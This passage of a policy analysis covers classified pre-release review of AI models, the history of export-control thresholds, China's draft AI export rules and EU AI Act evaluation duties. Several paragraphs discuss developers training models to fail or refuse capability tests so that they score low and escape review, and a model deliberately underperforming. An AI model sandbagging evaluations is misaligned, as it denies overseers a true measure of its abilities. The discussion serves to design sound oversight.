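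The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, the sentence refers to the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director the power both to set the threshold and to decide which models exceed it.

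Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30-day period therefore ends when those partners get the model, and public release may come later.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases. That seems possible if a developer hands over a nearly finished model while still running its own final tests, and the partner stage is short.

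Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so Commerce could still use export controls against a model, and did so ten days later. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not go to court to enforce the 30-day limit.

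Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers can decline to hand over a model under the program but can't decline the label. Before release, the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test a model, but once the model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, but the label could still give Commerce a reason to restrict the model.

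### What is known of the framework

An administration official said on August 3 that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026), but said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic (Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner listed among the open questions whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to AISI because it often tests American models before release.

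In August the White House told leading developers that the testing programme would exclude models with public weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers. Excluding models with public weights is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a review before release. If testers find a problem later, a company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

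It is also unclear how many developers take part. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He described talks with several developers but did not name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

Since September, officials have disclosed more about new bodies than about the benchmark. Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on October 4, alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times. The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton's priority is a system for reporting incidents,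 possibly a compulsory one. When the force met six developers on December 3, they discussed the separate White House accord and set dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Developers are supposed to report control incidents and near-misses to both the center and CAISSI, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These reports could help the NSA build realistic tests, but the agency has not said it uses them for this. The NSA is also setting up a mission center for AI, which is expected to be fully operational in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*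 (2026).

### The gated release of GPT-5.6

The best-documented review under the new policy took place before the framework was finished. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want government control over early access to become the norm for model releases, but that accepting the limit was the best route to wider access. The restriction lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

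The release resembled the order's partner stage, but without the measurement that is supposed to come first. The threshold was not due for another five weeks, and the government published no finding that GPT-5.6 was covered. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted in July that the procedures, standards and definitions were still not public. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials had measured a dangerous capability in GPT-5.6 or wanted to be careful with any new model of that size.

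OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that the process is voluntary, since a competitor's models had been offline for two weeks by then. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the announcement that the order had in practice set up a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion. However, OpenAI could have refused without breaking any licensing rule. Commerce would then have had to use export powers that no court has tested on hosted models.

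Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that this was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed the lack of preparation, particularly the failure to hire experts. The Semafor column is less critical but agrees on the facts. It says nobody has a finished method yet, so the government isn't hiding one.

The gate was still much better for customers than the June export order, because it made them wait two weeks for a new model, whereas the order took Fable 5 away from users, some of whom had built businesses on it. Organisations with early access could also use the new model to look for their own weaknesses before attackers had it.

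### The case for secrecy

Published test tasks get into training data, sometimes by accident, because developers collect so much text from the internet. AISI avoids this contamination by keeping its own networks secret.

Unlike most benchmarks, this one gives developers a reason to want a low score, which lets them avoid a review. A company that had the tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving its hacking ability intact. Regulators should worry more about artificially low scores than about inflated ones, which at worst cause an unnecessary review.

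The NSA has further reasons for secrecy that a civilian tester would not have. The most realistic hacking test would use unpatched flaws and the methods of foreign intelligence services. Publishing it would give those flaws to every attacker and reveal how much the agency knows about its adversaries. Even a bare list of tasks could show a foreign service which attacks American officials look for, allowing it to concentrate on others. The Semafor column adds that early access gives the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, and that officials would want to keep this private in any case.

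Secrecy also makes the test easier to change. If the NSA had to consult the public on every new task, models might saturate the test before the consultation ended.

These are good arguments for hiding the tasks, but much weaker ones for hiding everything else. AISI publishes the number of steps, the token limit and each model's success rate, and attackers learn little from knowing that The Last Ones has 32 steps. There is a better case for hiding the threshold, because developers have an incentive to score low, and a company that knows the limit is twenty networks may aim for nineteen. But companies will learn roughly where the limit is from the models that the NSA designates, and the largest companies will learn it first. Testers who try hard to elicit a model's ability and check whether it is holding back would be better protection than secrecy.

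### The case against secrecy

A developer needs to know about a review months in advance, when it schedules a release, signs contracts with customers and decides how much computing power to buy. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that if the threshold is classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered. Developers also had no chance to comment on the criteria, although agencies normally invite public comment before they adopt a federal standard. Developers outside the United States have a further problem, because their own governments may not like them giving an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency.

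Outsiders cannot check the measurement either. METR published all three of its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed only in how METR counted cheating. If the NSA had to choose how to count cheating, outsiders would see at most a designation and would not know whether another defensible method had produced the opposite result. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues for public, interpretable safety benchmarks. His *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) contrasts the summer's hacking incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check.

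The public now gets less information from the government about AI models than it did before. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The instruction cannot have covered everything, since CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July, but those don't cover the models that American companies are about to release.

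Secret criteria also make it easier to favour one company or punish another. If the NSA gave one developer's model a single attempt per network and a competitor's model ten, the competitor's model would look more dangerous, and neither company could prove why. No evidence has emerged that the agency has done this. Even an honest process helps large companies, because they can discuss the rules with officials. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Early access to the models is also valuable, and according to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had it in August, with no published criteria for choosing them.

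The NSA's own interests are a separate problem. Kosiba said that AI was improving so rapidly that the agency was being pushed to acquire and use it faster. The NSA therefore has an interest in getting dangerous hacking tools early while also deciding which models count as such tools, and a broad definition of "covered" would bring it more models. This does not necessarily distort the test, but it is a reason for somebody else to check the results.

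### De Mooy's questions and the Federation's proposals

De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
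| What makes a model covered? | A classified threshold of cyber capability | Publish the types of capability, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's procedure |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; no rule on extensions or expiry | Set a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
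| Who gets early access? | Partners that the government and the developer choose together | Publish the criteria for eligibility |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No procedure | Give written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority |
| What does the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish | Release yearly statistics and reports to Congress, and announce any restriction promptly with its basis |

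She would also allow only five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials who failed to report as required would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

Release by default is the most important of these ideas and the hardest to get right. It would stop an undecided review from becoming an indefinite ban. But it also rewards a developer that gives testers a faulty connection for the first three weeks, so the thirty days should start only when testers have a working model with its safeguards off. Even then, thirty days is short for people who must run long attacks, read the records of successful runs by hand and repeat the tests that went wrong. A fixed-length delay would help, provided officials could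 not keep renewing it.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, focuses on the fact that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Its October paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, cleared staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

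The research centres could catch technical errors without exposing classified tasks, which no public reviewer can do. They would be less useful against political pressure, because they are funded by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a centre might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a designation was wrong. Letting the assessors report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees would reduce this problem. The second proposal has fewer drawbacks, since a rural hospital or a power company can meet public criteria without learning anything about the test.

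### Public rules with secret tasks

The government could compromise between secrecy and publication by publishing the rules and keeping the tasks secret. De Mooy points to export controls, which have long combined public technical limits with classified methods of assessment. In her version, developers use a public screen to learn whether they face a review, and classified tests then establish what the model can do. The screen could be the computing power used in training, which a developer knows before training starts. However, computing power is a poor measure of danger because algorithms become more efficient and cheap additional training can add abilities without crossing the limit. It works better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to restrict.

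A capability threshold can also be public. Suppose the NSA published everything about the hypothetical 40-network test except the networks themselves, and added a few examples. A developer could then build 40 similar networks and test its own model first. If the two sets were equally hard, a model that solved 20 of the developer's networks would, 95% of the time, solve between about 11 and 29 of the government's. With a threshold of 20, a developer could be fairly confident of the outcome only if its own score was below about 12 or above about 28. Secret tasks therefore make planning less certain, but using 200 networks in each set would cut the margin of error from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

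The forecast would fail if the government's networks were harder than the examples or different in kind. The NSA could reduce this risk by publishing old networks when it replaces them, except those that reveal live vulnerabilities or intelligence methods. Developers could then see whether their practice sets were realistic, and researchers could look for faulty tasks. The agency would have to build new networks regularly, but it would have to do that anyway as models saturated the old ones.

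Developers would need to know five of the six parts of such a standard for it to guide them: the risk, the elicitation rules, the scoring rule, the threshold and the consequence. Publishing the threshold alone would not help, because the same invented model scored far above twenty under one scoring rule and far below it under another. The description of the risk could be general, such as "taking over a company network without human help", and would not have to list the attacks in the test. If the testers use classified hacking tools, the NSA could name public tools of similar power for developers to practise with.

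The results need different treatment. The developer should get its score and enough explanation to contest it, while the public needs to know that a restriction exists, which law it rests on and when it will end. The NSA can evidently comment publicly on what AI makes possible. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December the NSA told agencies how to strengthen their encryption after AI companies made new cryptographic discoveries, and joined a statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

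Even if the rules were public, developers could not verify that the secret networks match the published description. Someone with a security clearance, preferably from outside the organization that built the test, would have to inspect the networks.

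## Published thresholds in export control, from encryption to model weights

A published threshold lets an exporter work out whether it needs a licence, without holding a security clearance or asking an official. The United States used such thresholds for encryption and fast computers in the 1990s and adopted one for AI model weights in January 2025. China proposed its own in October 2026. The American thresholds are useful precedents because the government had to keep raising them or drop them.

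### Encryption keys

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of zeros and ones. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker with no better method has to try them one at a time, so each extra bit doubles the work. US policy depended on key length because key length largely determined whether the NSA could read what foreigners encrypted with American products.

In the early 1990s, most encryption products were on the US Munitions List, alongside guns and missiles. Companies applied to the State Department for export licences, and the NSA advised on whether to grant them. In 1992, the government and the software industry agreed on a faster route for mass-market programs that used either of two named ciphers with a key of at most 40 bits. Developers could design a product to fit the rule, but those who wanted to sell strong encryption at home had to maintain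 a weaker version for export.

The 40-bit limit soon looked too low. In August 1995, French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser, mostly using about 120 ordinary workstations. At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority obtain the keys.

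In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and could test about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key of a given length. On average, an attacker would find the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
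|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

In December 1998, the Commerce Department dropped the key recovery condition and let companies export 56-bit products after a one-time technical review. That month, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits.

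On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department stopped using key length to limit exports of most commercial encryption products. After one technical review, a company could sell encryption of any strength to private customers everywhere except in seven countries that the US government listed as sponsors of terrorism. It could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers who published source code didn't need a review, but had to send the government a copy or the web address. The control list still uses 56 bits as the key length above which the encryption rules apply.

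Customers no longer wanted 40-bit products because computers had become fast enough to break them. No machine could break 128-bit products by trying every key, but the government released them anyway, largely because foreign companies were already selling strong encryption. The controls were costing American exporters sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to keep out criminals. In a legal challenge to the controls, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code could be protected speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

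Key length measured the relevant risk unusually well, but it could overstate how hard encryption was to break. In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two graduate students at Berkeley, discovered that Netscape generated its keys partly from the computer's clock. This let them guess a key in about a minute, even in the 128-bit version sold to Americans.

The export versions also left software vulnerable long after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on export-grade encryption, which developers had never removed.

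### Computer speed

The government controlled fast computers because foreign militaries could use them to design weapons or break codes. It needed one number that would cover machines of very different designs, and until 2006 it used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For each processor, the exporter took the maximum calculating rate R and adjusted it for W, the number of bits the processor handled at once:

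theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + W/96)

A 64-bit processor counted in full and a 32-bit one at two-thirds. When processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each additional one at 75%. Four 64-bit processors sharing memory, each performing a billion operations a second (1,000 MTOPS), were therefore rated at 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

An exporter could calculate this from a specification sheet, but the result did not show how fast the machine would run a particular weapons simulation, which also depends on how quickly its processors exchange data.

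In 1994, the Clinton administration raised the export-control threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996, it sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the level above which civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence.

| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
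| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. In 1999, it was still low enough for Apple to advertise the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer subject to export restrictions. Congress slowed the updates by requiring a waiting period before an increase took effect, at first 180 days and later 60.

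The GAO criticised the thresholds repeatedly. In 1998, it found that the administration had relied for the 1996 levels on a study with too little evidence for its claim that machines of this power were already too widely available to control. In December 2000, it called the system ineffective because the limit applied to individual computers and buyers could link many weaker ones. The combined rating of 27 machines just under the 7,000 MTOPS limit is almost 190,000 MTOPS, although linked machines lose some speed communicating with each other. In 2002, the GAO concluded that the administration had not adequately justified that year's increase. It objected partly that the number was obsolete and partly that officials kept changing it without studying what foreign militaries could do with faster machines.

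In 2006, Commerce replaced the formula with adjusted peak performance. This measure multiplies each processor's peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed to apply one operation to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The result is expressed in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. A machine built from ordinary processors reached the first threshold, 0.75 weighted teraflops, at a peak of 2.5 teraflops, while a vector machine reached it at about 0.83.

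The new metric was simpler and better suited to machines with thousands of processors, but its threshold also had to be raised as computers got faster, to 8 by 2014 and 29 by 2018. The metric also counts only 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. When BIS restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, it had to write a separate measure for them.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

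In its last days, the Biden administration added an entry, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI law. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

Developers can estimate this total before training starts. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (individual weights) times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters reaches 10²⁶ after about 33 trillion tokens. That would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months at 40% of their top speed.

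A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for recipients based in the United States and 18 partner countries. BIS planned to review licence applications for most other recipients under a presumption of denial.

The rule did not cover models whose weights were public, because US export regulations generally do not apply to published technology. BIS also intended to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open ones, on the reasonable view that restricting a model does not improve security when anyone can download a better one. But this exemption, like the jailbreak scale, has a moving baseline. A developer in another country could free an American company's model from control by publishing a better one. Applying the exemption would also require comparing the models' capabilities, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

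BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These objections were to the whole rule, which also rationed AI chips by country, rather than to the 10²⁶ threshold. Because of the rescission, BIS never used the threshold to decide a real export case, and Commerce had no published threshold for model weights when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

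The number would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5 anyway. Entry 4E091 controlled weights, and Anthropic's customers received only answers.

### Computing power as a proxy for capability

Counting operations assumes that models trained with more computing power are more capable. This was broadly true of successive generations of models, but it can fail for two models from the same company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless the stronger model. Any threshold between the two totals would have controlled the weaker model and left the stronger one free. (OpenAI has not published either total, so Epoch had to infer them.)

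The reversal came from how OpenAI used its computing power. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on an enormous first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI put much more into post-training, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and the training process rewards good answers. Epoch argued that post-training a smaller model gave OpenAI more improvement for its money at the time. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so the reversal may have been temporary.

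Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 10²⁵ by spring 2027. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can reduce the amount further.

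The threshold therefore becomes outdated in two ways. As companies buy more chips, ordinary commercial models pass 10²⁶, while dangerous abilities become possible in models below it. Officials could fix the first problem for desktop computers by raising the limit, but raising a compute threshold would exempt even more capable models that were trained with less compute.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. In AISI's cyber tests, the same model could handle much longer tasks when allowed to use more tokens, although its training compute stayed the same.

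Training compute has advantages that no test offers. Developers know it before a model exists, and a model cannot lower it by refusing tasks or deliberately underperforming. But outsiders usually have to estimate it, and developers can disagree about whether to include abandoned training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Companies' totals would not be comparable until a rule settled these questions.

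### China's three tests for large models

China's draft adds other tests to the compute limit. It would amend a catalogue that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as one of China's three main lists of export-controlled items. The commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions in Announcement No. 48 on October 16, 2026, and 23 of them concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the 23.

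One of the restrictions covers the core technology of large models, which includes their weights, source code and architecture, and methods for training them and running them efficiently. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's top ten at the time of export.

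The ranking can be for overall performance or, according to ChinaTalk, for a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but doesn't name any of them. Rankings often differ, so an exporter may be unable to tell whether its model qualifies. Some of the criteria also have little to do with danger, so a modest model could need a licence because it is popular or unusually safe.

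The three tests would have very different effects. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, reports that no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached 10²⁶ operations, and that the highest totals were about 2 × 10²⁵. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

A model can exceed the parameter limit and stay far below the compute limit if it uses mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token and that many Chinese developers use. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion for each token. If Alibaba, its developer, trained it on 40 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the rule of thumb gives 6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

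Parameter count therefore suits Chinese models better than training compute does, but a developer could stay under the limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and training for longer. The limit may also become outdated quickly. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The article predicts that the restrictions will hamper Chinese laboratories as they train ever larger models.

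Separate entries cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data. (The Straits Times combines the data rule with the size test, but the law firms treat them separately.) Companies could not export models that were trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as a service. For less sensitive "important data", they would need a licence unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the training material. The 0.1% exemption would apply only if the data had not significantly improved the model's abilities in core research and the model did not reproduce the data. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens could include 40 billion tokens of important data within the 0.1% limit, enough to hold a very large collection of sensitive records.

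### China's cyber criteria

Other entries in the draft address offensive hacking directly, regardless of model size. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, summarises two of them. China would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and automatically changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets specified performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. It would restrict, but not prohibit, the export of AI technology that discovers software vulnerabilities and meets specified benchmarks.

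The distinction accounts for the fact that defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, but it is harder to apply to the target of an attack. Code that breaks into a hospital's server may also work against a ministry that runs the same software, so a laboratory test cannot easily separate a tool that threatens the government from one that does not. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a product's design purpose and actual functions as well as its technical scores. A general-purpose model has no single design purpose, which leaves officials considerable discretion.

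The draft would also require companies to get a licence to export software that detects AI-generated images, sound or video if its accuracy and recall are both at least 98%. Recall is the share of fakes that the software catches. Both figures depend on the test material. For example, a detector could catch 99% of last year's fakes but 60% of those from a new generator. The limit therefore works only if exporters and officials test with the same examples.

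### What counts as an export

China's commerce ministry has answered the legal question that the court never reached in the Fable 5 case. The ministry told journalists, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that a company does not export a restricted model's technology by letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a connection to its servers. Installing the model abroad for local use does count as exporting the technology, although an automatic licence may be available when the servers belong to the company itself. Under this approach, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers in June while officials reviewed transfers of the weights.

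This makes sense if the aim is to keep control of Chinese technology, but it does less to prevent cyberattacks. A foreign hacker can get help from a hosted model without obtaining its weights, so preventing such attacks would depend on the provider's safeguards and monitoring.

The rule is even more lenient toward open models. The controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain, and Akin reads this exemption as covering prohibited entries too. Companies that want to publish restricted technology could receive an automatic licence. ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

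### Registration and the response to the draft

While the licence requirements are still proposals, the duty to register already applies to all 40 technologies, including exports that companies had started but not finished by October 16. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists four situations in which a company must register:

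- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- A foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology.
- The ministry specifically asks it to register.

The third item reflects Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the deal in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had it reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk concludes that similar deals would in future need an export licence, even if the company moved its headquarters abroad.

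Registrants must report the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. Companies decide for themselves whether the draft entries cover their technology, so the ambiguity of the top-ten test already affects them. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for such exports. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. Registration gives officials evidence about who would need a licence before they fix the thresholds, unlike the American rule of 2025 and the June letter.

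The comment period closed on November 15. Akin wrote five days later that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty remained unsettled. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

Some developers had already changed their models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive cyber abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

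The timing suggests that the draft influenced these decisions, but the companies had other reasons too. The security firm CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm. Z.ai had carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers cannot download. Without a common test, it is hard to tell whether the models have "weaker offensive abilities" or only refuse more often.

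### Verification, closeness to the risk and ageing

The four attempts differ in who can check the threshold, how closely it tracks the danger, and how long it stays useful. China's draft has two rows because its size and ranking tests have little in common with its cyber criteria.

| Threshold | Who can check it | Connection to the risk | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key length | Anyone who can examine the product | Close: sets the work of trying every key | Public attacks on 40 and 56 bits within a few years |
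| Computer performance | Anyone with the specifications | Moderate: shows what a machine could calculate, not its use | Limit doubled about every 16 months from 1995 to 2002 |
| US limit of 10²⁶ operations | Mainly the developer | Weak: counts what went into training | Abilities become cheaper while ordinary models grow |
| Chinese size and ranking tests | Anyone with the weights can count parameters; ranks depend on the list chosen | Weak: large, popular or efficient models may be harmless | Parameter limit may soon cover routine models; ranks change with each release |
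| Chinese cyber criteria | Anyone able to run the same agreed test | Close: concern hacking ability itself | Models may saturate the test |

For AI models, the measurements that are easiest to check are the least informative about danger. Hacking ability is a better basis for a restriction, but measuring it requires an agreed test. Encryption was easier to measure because key length was simple to check and closely related to the risk. Encryption controls still lost their usefulness once foreign competitors sold equally strong encryption. An American limit on hacking ability would face the same problem if Chinese developers published equally capable models.

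A rule's scope also depends on how it combines its tests. China's draft controls a large model that meets any one of the three, so a flaw in one test, such as ranking models by popularity, brings in models that the other two would exclude. The ministries could instead use size only to select models for a cyber test, much as De Mooy proposes for the American framework. A small model trained by distillation might still escape testing, so officials would need the power to test models below the size limit when they had specific evidence of danger.

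Each of these thresholds needs a date for its next review. The Chinese ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field develops, but it has not said how often it will review the list. At the rate the American computer threshold rose, a limit left unchanged for four years would be about eight times too low.

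## Evaluation duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union uses training compute to decide which models need testing, and any decision to restrict a model comes later. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task, and requires developers to evaluate the most capable ones. The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or what result is too high. A voluntary code of practice describes much of the method, and companies decide the rest.

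### The 10²⁵ presumption

Under Article 51 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) has such capabilities. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 100 billion parameters passes this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The largest Chinese models are also above the threshold.

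The total includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, a disputed point that the law settles in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble.

Because compute is a weak proxy for danger, the Act allows exceptions to its compute limit. A developer whose model exceeds the limit can argue that it still poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, so it could designate a small distilled model if it had evidence that the model was dangerous. Article 51 also lets the Commission change the limit and add benchmarks without new legislation, so it could probably make a hacking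 test part of the classification.

Misclassifying a harmless model as risky has milder consequences under the EU AI Act than under an export threshold. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must test it and complete paperwork, but can sell it without a licence.

### The Code, harmonised standards and other methods

Article 55 requires the developer of a model in this class to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also run adversarial tests on the model and document the results, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The developer must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

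Evaluations can't easily be both "standardised" and "state of the art", because interested parties can take years to agree on a standard, while AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks became too easy for the best models within months. The Act does not specify a protocol, so a company can follow the Code of Practice or a European harmonised standard, if one exists, or use its own method.

| Route | Who writes the method | What the company gains | Position at the end of 2026 |
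|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | A recognised way to show compliance | In use since August 2025 |
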